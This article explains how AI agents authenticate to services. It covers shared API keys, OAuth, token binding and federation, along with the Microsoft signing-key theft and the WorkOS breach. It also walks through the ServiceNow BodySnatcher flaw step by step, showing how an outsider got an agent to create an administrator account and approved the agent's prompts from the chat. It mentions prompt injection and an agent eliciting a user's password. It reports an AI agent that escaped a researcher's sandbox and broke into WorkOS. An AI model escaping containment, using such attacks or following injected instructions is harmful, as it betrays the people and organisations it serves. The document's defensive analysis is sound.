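# Shared credentials and missing cryptographic identity as an attack surface for AI agents

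## What a service knows about the agent that calls it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools and other services. It may search a mailbox, book a meeting or change a record in a database. Services that hold anything of value require a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate, before granting access. Many agents present a credential that is not their own, such as a key that several programs share, a token that a software vendor holds for its customers, or the login of the person they work for. The service then cannot tell which agent is calling, who it is acting for, or whether the caller is using a stolen copy of the credential.

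Ordinary software has had this trouble for decades. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity and security specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, treats most of the identity problems of agents as old ones that companies are bringing back in their hurry to get something working. But agents add a difficulty. A conventional program responds to a clear instruction, such as a click on a button, in the way its code specifies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, points out that an agent has to work out what its user wants from much less explicit material, such as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice command. It then chooses its own steps. This makes knowing who sent a request even more important for anyone who later has to explain it.

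### One request, four credentials

In the example used here, an office assistant agent works for Maria, a salesperson at a company that sells kitchen equipment. The agent reads her mail and updates the customer database, which an outside provider hosts. When a customer writes that it has moved, the agent finds the customer's record and sends the provider one request to change the delivery address of customer 4417. The versions below differ only in the credential the agent uses for this request, and nearly everything the provider can establish about the caller depends on that credential.

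In the simplest setup, engineers give all ten of the company's agents the same API key, a secret string that lets any program holding it call a service. When the office assistant sends a request to change an address, it includes the key. The provider looks up the key, finds that it belongs to the company's service account (an account for software rather than a person), and makes the change. The log records that the service account changed an address at 10:14. The provider can't tell from the request whether the caller was the office assistant, the invoicing agent, a forgotten test script or an outsider who found the key in a file.

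Maria may instead have given the agent her own password, or let it work in a browser where she has already logged in. The log then shows that Maria changed the address. The agent can also do whatever else Maria can do, such as exporting the whole customer list. NIST describes the same problem: an agent running on an employee's computer under the employee's account acts as the employee, with all the employee's access, and may do things the employee neither understood nor agreed to.

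A better arrangement gives the agent its own token, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or company grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Maria approves the grant on a screen that lists what the agent may do. The company's identity provider, which verifies users and programs and issues signed statements about them to other services, then issues the token. (Accepting such statements from another organisation is called federation.) In this example, the token identifies the office assistant and Maria, the person it works for. It permits only changes to contact details and expires after an hour. The log shows that the office assistant changed the address on Maria's behalf. An attempt to export the customer list fails.

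The token can still be copied. Someone who finds it in a log file can use it from anywhere until the hour is up, and the provider will record the thief's requests under the office assistant's name. Requiring the agent to sign each request prevents this. The agent holds a private key that it never sends to anyone, and the identity provider ties the token to the matching public key. With each request, the agent signs a short statement that covers the address it is calling, the time and a number it uses only once. The provider that receives the request checks the signature against the public key. A thief who has only the token cannot produce a valid signature or reuse an old one for a new request. NIST names one standard for this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, and recommends it against many kinds of token theft.

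Even then, the provider can establish only that something with access to the private key sent the request. An intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to sign with the key without removing it from the machine. An attacker may also use prompt injection, which means planting text in what an agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. If the customer's email contained such text, the assistant could sign the attacker's request and every check would pass. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technologies for agents, gives this as one reason why a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient for trusting what an agent does.

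In many installations, the assistant reaches the database through a connector. The connector often follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to tools and data. South reported in October 2025 that MCP did not yet fully standardise how the connector authenticates to the service behind it, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. An agent can therefore present a strong credential to the connector while the database receives a key that the connector uses for all its callers.

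### What a credential proves

A request goes through three steps before the service executes it. In identification, the caller claims an identity, such as the office assistant. In authentication, the service checks that claim. In authorisation, it decides whether the caller may do what it asks, based on the credential's scope, which is the set of actions and data the credential permits. South describes the service's question as whether an agent may perform a given action, for a given party, at a given time. When the agent works for a person, the service, or an identity provider it trusts, has to authenticate the agent's software and the user separately, and record what the user agreed to delegate.

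A shared API key identifies an account, not the caller using it. It authenticates the caller only by showing that the caller has the key, and it authorises the caller to do whatever the account may do. NIST states that API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity". It also states that API keys give broad access with no scope, which is true of the typical key, although some services issue restricted ones.

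A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who presents it. API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens work the same way. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the caller must also sign with a private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. A caller has a cryptographic identity if its identifier is tied to such a key and it signs to prove that it holds the key.

Delegation and impersonation differ in whose name goes into the record. An assistant with its own token is Maria's delegate. It acts for her under its own name, so the records show both of them. If it logs in with her password instead, it impersonates her, and the records show only Maria. If a customer later complains about a changed address, Maria can truthfully deny changing it, but the company has no evidence either way if the assistant used her password. NIST says this distinction matters most in financial transactions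 and the sharing of health information, because the parties there need records that nobody can plausibly disown.

A token can record a delegation correctly and still work for a thief, as the assistant's plain bearer token did. Delegation doesn't settle every case either. If the assistant is in a chat channel for the whole sales team, it acts for several people with different permissions at once, and South found no popular protocol that supports this.

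### What sharing a key does

When several agents share one key, the key must give access to everything any of them needs. The office assistant needs addresses and the invoicing agent needs payment records, so each agent can access both. An attacker who tricks the assistant with a planted email can also get the payment records, which the assistant never needed.

The key can also leak from any place where an agent keeps it. NIST lists configuration files, plain-text notes and logs as places where credentials are often left unprotected. Agents also send keys across networks and pass them through tools as they work. If ten agents share one key, it can leak from any of their installations, so it is only as safe as it is in the least careful one.

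After an incident, investigators might see in the logs that a service account downloaded 40,000 customer records on a Tuesday night, but not whether an agent malfunctioned, an employee ran a script or an intruder broke in. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025 and found that only 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. Shared keys are only one cause of this problem, but they are enough to cause it on their own, because better logging at the service cannot recover information that the request never contained.

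Finally, the company cannot cut off just one holder of the key. If it cancels the key to stop a misbehaving assistant, invoicing stops as well, and engineers have to install a new key in nine other places before work resumes. That gives them a reason to delay an urgent cancellation. Yet in a second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 49% named disabling identities or revoking tokens as a way they contain an agent, more than named any other measure.

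The same difficulty arises when a company retires an agent. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and most of those pilots left working credentials behind. If a pilot used a shared key, the company can't revoke its access without disrupting every agent still using that key.

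### Ten agents, one key

In an invented example, ten agents each work with a different service, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking its credential. If every agent has its own key, which opens only its own service, the expected number of exposed services is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year.

If all ten agents share one key that opens all ten services, the company avoids a leak only if every agent does, which has a probability of 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The chance of a leak is 1 - 0.98^10, or 18.3%. A leak exposes all ten services, so the expected exposure is 10 × 0.183 = 1.83 services a year, about nine times as much as with separate keys.

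The chance that at least one of the ten agents leaks a key in a given year is 18.3%, whether they share one key or hold separate ones. But a leaked shared key exposes more services, and the difference grows with the number of agents. With a hundred agents on the same assumptions, the expected exposure is 2 services a year with separate keys and 86.7 with a single key, about 43 times as much. In the ten-agent case, sharing would break even only if a single key were so much easier to guard that each agent's yearly chance of leaking it fell from 2% to about 0.2%.

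These figures assume that leaks are independent. If the engineers issue ten separate keys but put them in one file that every agent reads, an intruder who gets in through any one agent takes all ten. If every leak is of that kind, the chance is again 18.3% and the expected exposure is again 1.83. Separate keys would still limit the damage when one leaks alone, say in one agent's log, because that key opens only one service. The provider could also still tell the agents apart and cancel one agent's key without canceling the rest. But most of the protection against theft came from keeping the keys in different places.

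### How common shared keys are

Otsuka and colleagues give the most widely circulated figures, writing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. They took these numbers from Gravitee's report *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. Gravitee sells software for managing AI agents and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call services), so it has an interest in the finding.

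The sources describe the sample differently. Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) says that the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology leaders in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, at firms with at least 250 employees. Another Gravitee release (2026) describes this research as part of the larger report, but OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives the report's sample as 919 executives and practitioners. Neither release mentions shared keys, so it is unclear which group answered the question about them.

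The wording behind the 45.6% figure is also uncertain. Otsuka and colleagues present shared keys and borrowed human logins as what "the remainder" use, as if each organisation had picked one answer. Other sources describe the 45.6% more narrowly, as the share of teams that use shared API keys when one agent authenticates to another. The figure is a sign that the practice is widespread, but not a reliable measure of how widespread.

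Other surveys found roughly similar results, but their questions differ too much for close comparison. In the second of the Cloud Security Alliance surveys, from January 2026, 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which a company issues to a single running program after checking its environment. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many organisations evidently used more than one of these methods. That survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions. In the autumn 2025 survey, which the identity vendor Strata paid for, 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, though a static key is not necessarily shared.

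By contrast, credential sharing appeared rare in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for the security vendor Cequence. SecureWorld reports that 54.5% said they require and enforce a unique identity for each agent, and only 3% acknowledged that agents share or inherit credentials. Another 32.2% said they have the requirement on paper but enforce it inconsistently. Some of their agents presumably share credentials too, so 3% looks like a minimum. The leaders may also be overconfident, since 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% said they limit each agent's access to its task.

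The largest and most recent survey is by Postman, a company that makes tools for building and using APIs, which asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program that calls their APIs, about a third give each agent its own identity, and about four in ten have not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Postman also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells Passport, which Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, presents as a cure for the spread of credentials.

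In Postman's survey, companies that call themselves "API-first" (they design the interface before the software around it) are more likely than others to keep an inventory of their agents and to give each one its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. Pogorelec attributes the higher rate to API-first companies running many more agents, but the survey cannot establish that. Its API-first group also leans towards executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do from day to day.

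## How people log in across organisations

Companies had a version of this problem with people long before they had agents. When an employee uses software run by another company, that company has to know who is logging in. The usual solution is federation, in which the outside company accepts a signed statement from the employer's identity provider. Federation is a useful standard of comparison for agents because the service can identify both the user and the organisation that vouches for them.

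### One login, step by step

Suppose Maria, the salesperson from the earlier example, opens the customer database herself. The provider that hosts it holds no password for her. She types her work email address, and the database recognises her company's domain and redirects her browser to the company's identity provider. The redirect carries an identifier for the database, the address the browser should return to, and a nonce, which is a random number the database generates for this login alone.

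The identity provider now asks Maria for her password and a second factor, such as a tap on a hardware security key, and confirms that her account is still active. If she has already logged in that morning, it may not ask again, which is why people call the arrangement single sign-on. The provider then sends her browser back to the database with a short, single-use code. The database's server contacts the identity provider directly, authenticates itself, and exchanges the code for a signed statement about Maria. The statement never passes through her browser, where malicious software could copy it.

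This procedure is OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and the signed statement is called an ID token. The token is a short text with named fields, and the database compares each field with the expected value. SAML, an older standard that many large companies still use, does the same job with a signed document that usually travels through the browser.

| Field | In Maria's token | What the database checks |
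|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | This is the provider the company registered for its staff |
| Subject | A permanent identifier for Maria | It matches an account in the database |
| Audience | The customer database | The provider issued the token for this application |
| Expiry | 9:05 | That time has not passed |
| Nonce | The random number | It matches the one sent with the redirect |

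Before these checks, the database verifies the signature with the identity provider's published public key. A valid signature shows that the provider issued the statement and nobody has altered it since. The remaining checks stop a genuine statement from being accepted outside the login it was issued for. If the database ignored the audience field, the operator of a dishonest application that Maria had also logged in to could present the token issued to that application and log in as her. The nonce stops an attacker from substituting a token from a different login.

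Once the checks pass, the database starts a session and sends Maria's browser a cookie, which the browser returns with every request. Federation strengthens the login but does much less to protect the session afterward, because the cookie is a bearer token and anyone who copies it can take over the session until it ends.

### What the company gains

The database never holds Maria's password, so an intruder who copies its user records gets no password to try elsewhere. The company also decides in one place how its staff must log in. If it starts requiring hardware security keys, every application behind the identity provider gets the stricter check on the same day, without the vendors having to build anything.

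The advantage of federation is clearest when an employee leaves. Suppose the company uses 40 outside applications with separate passwords, and administrators have a 1% chance of overlooking any given account. The chance that the employee keeps at least one working account is 1 - 0.99^40, or about 33%. With federation, an administrator disables one account and the employee can't log in to any of the 40 applications. Sessions that are already open may continue until they expire, unless the application accepts a sign-out message from the identity provider. Programs that Maria gave access to can also keep that access after she can no longer log in.

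NIST grades these arrangements in its Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, whose fourth revision dates from 2025. The guidelines rate separately how carefully someone established who a person is, how strongly that person logs in, and how well the federation protects the signed statement. The scale for federation has three levels:

- **Federation Assurance Level 1** requires a signed statement that names its audience, which may include more than one application. A user may connect an application to the identity provider without any earlier agreement between the two organisations.
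- **Level 2** requires that earlier agreement and a statement for a single application. The application must also guard against injection, in which an attacker inserts a statement obtained elsewhere.
- **Level 3** adds proof of possession. Maria must also show the application directly that she holds a particular key.

At level 3, a thief cannot log in with just a copy of the statement. If the application keeps its own record of Maria's key, even a forged statement with a valid signature is not enough. But few commercial applications require level 3, and below it the statement is a bearer token, though a short-lived one with a single purpose.

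### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

Federation moves much of the risk to the identity provider. Anyone who holds its signing key can sign a statement about any user, and the applications that trust the provider will accept it. Storm-0558, a hacking group that US investigators link to China, did this with a Microsoft key in May and June 2023.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major incidents for the US government, published its account of the intrusion in 2024. The attackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Strong passwords and second factors could not protect the victims, because the mail service accepted a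 forged token as proof that the user had already logged in.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. Even an active key for personal accounts should not have opened business mailboxes, but Microsoft's mail service confirmed that the signature was valid without checking whether the key was authorised for business accounts. Because this check, which is similar to the issuer check in Maria's login, was missing, the group could use one key to get into government mail. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

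State Department staff discovered the intrusion through an alert they had written themselves. The alert used a detailed mail log that Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

Stealing a signing key, like stealing the API key that the ten agents share, exposes everyone who depends on it. But specialists can keep a signing key in dedicated hardware, whereas each of the ten agents needs a copy of the API key. Companies that federate therefore accept a small chance of a very large loss in exchange for far fewer ordinary losses. That seems a good trade for most of them, provided that the identity provider replaces its keys and the applications carry out every check. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security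 guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens across single sign-on, federation and API access.

### The breach at WorkOS

A more recent breach at WorkOS, a login provider, was much less serious for its customers. WorkOS sells single sign-on to software companies, so its production systems sit between many businesses' identity providers and the applications their employees use. On 30 October 2026 it discovered that someone had been copying records in bulk from an internal tool. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published three days later, reported no evidence of access to application data or production services.

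WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) confirmed on 6 November that the breach had affected only sales and customer support data. The exposed records included business contact details, excerpts from support discussions and information on the health of customers' login connections. A limited number of the support messages contained end users' email addresses. WorkOS lists no passwords, tokens or signing keys among the exposed data, and its account gives no indication that the intruder could log in as a customer's employee.

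An independent forensics firm hired by WorkOS validated the findings. Some caution is still reasonable, because early estimates of this kind can grow. Okta, a much larger login provider, at first estimated that its 2023 breach affected about 184 clients, roughly 1% of its customers. The following month, Insurance Journal (2023) reported that an audit had found more stolen data than Okta first thought.

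An AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment got into the tool over the public internet. It used a predictable credential that WorkOS had intended only for developers working on their own machines, so federation was not involved. The agent first got in on 25 October, five days before an employee noticed unusual activity in a connected system. By 2 November, WorkOS knew that the intruder was using an AI-assisted attack framework, but it learned who was responsible only when the researcher came forward.

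### Where the login assumes a person

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines cover people and do not explicitly address authentication between machines. Much of Maria's login depends on her being a person. OpenID Connect and SAML, for example, both pass messages through a browser with someone using it, and an agent running on a server may have neither a browser nor a user present. In simple cases, OAuth avoids this problem by letting a program authenticate to an authorisation server with its own credential and receive a token directly.

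Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth as a partial fit for agents and SAML as a failure, because SAML's design depends on sessions and browsers. This is slightly harsh on SAML, since an OAuth extension lets a program exchange a SAML statement for a token without a browser, although a person normally still has to log in first to obtain the statement.

The consent screen causes more trouble. Maria sees it rarely and has time to read it, but an agent on a long task may need approval for another tool or data source every few minutes. NIST compares these repeated requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. Users who are asked too often start clicking "allow" without reading, so the recorded approvals are weak evidence of what they wanted.

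Otsuka and colleagues have a similar objection to Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that lets a program request approval through a person's own device. The OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents rely on this standard, but Otsuka and colleagues think it can't keep up with how fast autonomous agents act.

The connector protocol MCP has an elicitation feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to obtain the user's password and then impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information. Some model providers are trying out "flight plans", which reduce interruptions by having the user approve a course of action in advance.

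A second factor shows that the person who knows the password also has a particular phone, key or fingerprint. An agent can't carry a device or give a fingerprint. Engineers can give it the secret that an authenticator app uses to calculate six-digit codes, but the agent then stores that secret with the password, and an intruder gets both at once. For software, the nearest equivalent to a second factor is the check on its environment that a program must pass to receive a workload identity. For agents that act for consumers, NIST reports that the standards body FIDO is looking at authenticators tied to the user's identity, though the work is at an early stage.

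Maria also has an employment record. When she resigns, the personnel department records her last day, which prompts an administrator to close her account. There is no similar process when an organisation stops using an agent, which helps explain why so many abandoned pilot projects left working credentials behind.

Short-lived agents can leave behind tokens that still work. Suppose a company starts 200 agents an hour at a steady rate, and each works for three minutes with a token that lasts an hour. At any moment 200 tokens are valid, but only 10 belong to running agents. The other 190 belong to agents that have finished, but a thief could still use them. If each token lasted five minutes, about 17 would be valid at any moment, including the 10 in use. OAuth already permits such short lifetimes. NIST observes that not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realises that the credentials should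 be short-lived too.

A person can be in only one place, and security systems rely on this when they block an account that logs in from Lisbon and, twenty minutes later, from Singapore. But a hundred copies of one agent may legitimately be running across both cities. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies at the same time, and that nobody can keep an instance unique without binding it to hardware. Agents may also keep no memory between sessions.

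The question "who was it?" has one answer for Maria but may have several for an agent. Otsuka and colleagues separate four: the trained model, the agent as someone configured it with instructions and tools, the single running process (the workload), and the authority that a person or organisation delegated to it. A hundred copies can share a model and a configuration. Workload identity can be used to distinguish the copies, but it does not cover their instructions, which an attacker can change through prompt injection.

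Agents also start other agents. Maria's assistant might pass part of a task to a research agent, which passes a document to a translation agent. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it, and the service at the end of the chain should be able to confirm this. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but provides no adequate way to verify several in a row. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly concludes that OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML are acceptable for limited uses, such as a single agent or a person dealing directly with one, but badly insufficient for many interacting agents.

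### Extend the existing standards or start again

Specialists disagree about what follows from these mismatches. NIST's staff hold that secure agent systems should build on existing standards. Their best argument is that security teams have known for years how to avoid the failures seen so far. Inside a company, engineers can already use OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for issuing identities to running programs, to identify an agent and limit what it may do. Engineers can also issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a single audience today.

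NIST also describes extensions that address some of the gaps. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for a specific action, such as changing one customer's address, instead of general permission to edit records. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the terms of the original request along a chain of services and agents, so that permissions narrow at each step. A new design would have to solve the same problems from scratch, and companies would presumably keep sharing keys in the meantime.

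The Microsoft and WorkOS breaches support this view. Preventing them did not require a new theory of identity, even though the intruder at WorkOS was an AI agent.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can build an identity system for agents by relaxing or extending one designed for humans. They compare people and agents on what they are made of, how long they persist, how well anyone can verify them, and their legal standing. Their case is strongest where the differences combine. When Maria logs in, the company can assume that she is the person it hired, with the same memory and character as yesterday, and it can hold her responsible for what she does. An agent's configuration may change after the company registers it, and the same input can produce different outputs. The agent has no legal personality, so a person or organisation has to be responsible for what it does, and the records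 may not show which one. Proving an agent's identity at login is therefore a weaker guide to what it will do than proving a person's.

The two positions overlap. NIST defends existing standards, including SPIFFE, which was designed for software rather than people. Otsuka and colleagues object to extending human systems, but they rate SPIFFE and related work on workload identity as ready for production use. Both agree that asking a person to approve every step will fail.

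Much of the remaining gap comes from how identity is defined. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity to include whether it behaves as its operators declare. By that measure Maria's login is also inadequate, because the identity provider cannot predict whether she will sell the customer list. Companies handle that risk with permissions, monitoring and employment law. Unpredictable behaviour justifies giving agents narrower permissions and closer monitoring than people get, but it is a weak reason to discard the systems that establish who is calling.

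The objection about chains is harder to answer, and NIST does not claim to have settled it. Its staff accept that current standards will have to evolve. They also concede that an agent with strictly limited authority may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential, and that a business may be unable to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer. A reader commented under the post that permission is fixed at one moment, but an agent may then change tools or hand work to another agent. Each step can be valid even when the overall result no longer matches what the user agreed to. Transaction Tokens might carry the original terms along the chain, but someone still has to write terms precise enough to check against.

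Other contributors take positions between these two. South sees usable resources for today's agents but open questions about highly autonomous ones. A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems whose use and deployment are still maturing. By that account, much of the problem is that companies have not yet implemented what the standards already allow.

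Standards bodies are meanwhile working on several designs. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reviews them after a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Two independent proposals share the name AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's rather different one now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation.

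A third proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), combines existing standards into an overall architecture. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By December, Flanagan was listing it as work within the IETF's workload identity group, which suggests that building on existing standards has gained some support there.

### NIST's agent identity project

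NIST hopes to test the existing standards in practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working demonstrations with industry. NIST published the concept paper on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April on questions including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. Companies that federate their human logins settled most of these questions for their staff years ago.

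*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference talk for 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration as planned. By then, NIST had published two posts drawing on the work, the August post on old failures and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which appeared on 27 October.

NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". In mid-November, NIST announced a summary of the comments and invited further feedback with no fixed deadline. It had not yet published the draft project description, which would set out what the centre intends to build.

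## The ServiceNow flaw, where every customer shared one secret

An attacker may be able to bypass single sign-on even when a company has set it up correctly. Aaron Costello, who leads security research at the software security company AppOmni, found such a flaw in October 2025 in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. An outsider who had an administrator's email address and a secret that was the same in every affected customer's system could get one of ServiceNow's AI agents to create a new administrator account. AppOmni calls the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

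### Why outside programs needed a way in

Employees use ServiceNow to report a broken laptop, order equipment or reset a password. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies are customers. Each customer has its own copy of the system, called an instance, with its own users, records and permissions.

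ServiceNow lets outside programs connect to its chatbot, Virtual Agent, through the Virtual Agent API, so that employees can ask for things like a laptop without leaving Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow's *Exploring Virtual Agent API* explains that a company can connect a chat tool this way, or have its main chatbot pass support requests to Virtual Agent. If Maria asks for a laptop in Slack, a connector sends her message to her company's ServiceNow instance. Virtual Agent identifies her request and sends its answer to a return address that an administrator had set up.

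The instance must verify that the message came from the company's own connector and that Maria wrote it. In a customer guide last updated in October 2025, Victor Chen of ServiceNow says the platform authenticates the connector. If that succeeds, the platform can match the user to a ServiceNow account by the email address in the connector's request. ServiceNow calls this matching auto-linking. The instance never authenticates Maria herself and relies on the connector to send the right email address.

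That can be reasonable when the connector gets the address from a trustworthy source. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, which covers the ready-made connections to Slack and Teams, includes a sample script that reads the address from the chat platform's reply. Maria has already logged in to that platform, so the connector isn't relying only on the caller's word for the address.

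The chatbot was also fairly limited, because it matched each message to a "topic", a workflow a developer had defined in advance, and could do only what that topic allowed. ServiceNow then added AI agents and prepared to let agents on other companies' platforms give them work. Its Now Assist AI Agents application included new connectors for this purpose, starting with version 5.0.24 according to AppOmni.

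Customers received these connectors before the feature they were meant for was generally available. In a ServiceNow community thread, *Does ServiceNow Support A2A yet?*, someone replied on 21 October 2025 that support for outside agents would arrive in December. Costello reported the flaw two days later.

### The same secret in every instance

Each of the new connectors authenticated with a secret that worked like a password. ServiceNow shipped them with the same secret in every customer's instance and did not change it. Under ServiceNow's usual procedure, described in its 2024 *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication*, an administrator at each customer creates the token.

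A secret that comes with every copy of a product is hard to keep, because someone who finds it in one copy can use it against all the others. It also does very little to identify the caller. The ten agents in the earlier example shared a key, but they all belonged to one company. With the ServiceNow secret, an instance couldn't distinguish its own company's agent from an outsider.

AppOmni found that Virtual Agent still treated a caller who presented only the shared secret as an unauthenticated outsider with no special rights. To act as an employee, the caller also had to get the instance to link the conversation to that employee's account.

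### An email address in place of a login

With the new connectors, a caller who had presented the secret needed only the email address of any existing user, and no second factor, to obtain that link. The instance then treated the rest of the conversation as coming from that user. An email address is a useful identifier because colleagues and customers know it, which also makes it useless as proof of identity.

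Account linking is easy to get wrong, even for programmers who are trying to secure it. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, describes a similar flaw in Sentry, an error-tracking service. When someone first uses single sign-on with an email address that already has a Sentry account, Sentry asks for confirmation before linking the sign-on to that account. The vulnerable code didn't properly check who was confirming. Four solutions written by coding agents checked only that somebody was logged in, not that this person owned the account, so an attacker logged in under their own name could confirm a link to a victim's account.

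An outsider with the ServiceNow secret could impersonate anyone whose email address they knew, but AppOmni judged that these two faults alone carried relatively little risk. The best attack it describes using only these faults is to pose as an administrator and message a human support worker, asking for an account for a new contractor. Some companies had no support workers on the channel. At companies that did, the workers' replies went to a preset return address that the attacker couldn't read, so the attacker couldn't have sensibly answered a worker who asked a question first.

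This assessment assumes that the company's chatbot topics were harmless. A company with a topic for changing payroll details, for example, might have been at greater risk.

### How the agent turned impersonation into takeover

ServiceNow had also built a separate interface for outside agents, which required a ServiceNow login. Costello found that this interface converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. A topic that customers could not open in the normal design tool then started the requested AI agent. A caller using the Virtual Agent API could request this topic directly, without the login that the other interface required.

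Until then, people who worked with the platform generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only if the company had deployed it to a chat channel with the AI features switched on. Costello found that an agent could run as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it. The instance identified the user by email address, so an outsider who supplied an administrator's address could run agents with an administrator's rights.

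The attacker still needed an agent capable of doing damage. The AI application came with several example agents, including one for managing records, which had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts in one table and their assigned roles in another, so this agent could create a user and make that user an administrator. The agent's internal identifier was the same in every instance, as was the administrator role's, so an attacker could use the same attack against many companies.

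In his demonstration, Costello started with no account on the system. He impersonated an administrator and told the agent to create a user and give it the administrator role. He then set the new user's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The agent also got around the obstacle that had made the attack on support staff so weak. Assigning a role requires the new account's internal identifier, which the attacker couldn't learn because they couldn't see any replies. But the agent had the identifier because it had just created the account. Costello put both steps, creating the account and assigning the role, into one plain-English instruction and left the agent to carry the identifier from the first to the second.

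ServiceNow's one precaution here was to run the tool in a supervised mode, so the agent had to ask for approval before creating the user and again before assigning the role. But it asked in the same conversation where the attacker was posing as the administrator. Costello could not see the requests, so he waited until the agent was likely to be asking, then sent a short message telling it to go ahead. A request to the real administrator's phone would have been a much better safeguard, since the attacker could not have answered it with a chat message.

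### A second door past single sign-on

Suppose Maria's company requires its administrators to log in through its identity provider with a hardware security key. An impostor without that key cannot log in through a browser. But the connector accepted a secret and an email address, and never contacted the identity provider. The company's login rules would not have applied to the impersonation, and the identity provider would have had no login to record or block.

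AppOmni argues that forcing every login through single sign-on would not have stopped Costello, even though he used an ordinary login page at the end. An attacker could have told the agent to switch direct logins back on, or to create a new interface that let anyone read and change records without authentication.

The attack would also have been hard to recognise afterwards. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started a conversation. An investigator would have to check other evidence, such as whether the IP address in the transaction logs was unusual for that administrator, or whether the new account had an email address from outside the company. Investigators might well suspect the administrator first, because the administrator's name would be on every step of the conversation.

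### Severity, fix and evidence of attacks

ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official vulnerability record. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 9.8 under an older version. The scores are so high because an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account or any action by the victim.

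AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the AI. In this attack, the language model followed instructions from someone the platform had wrongly accepted as an administrator. The model did not malfunction, and planted text did not manipulate it.

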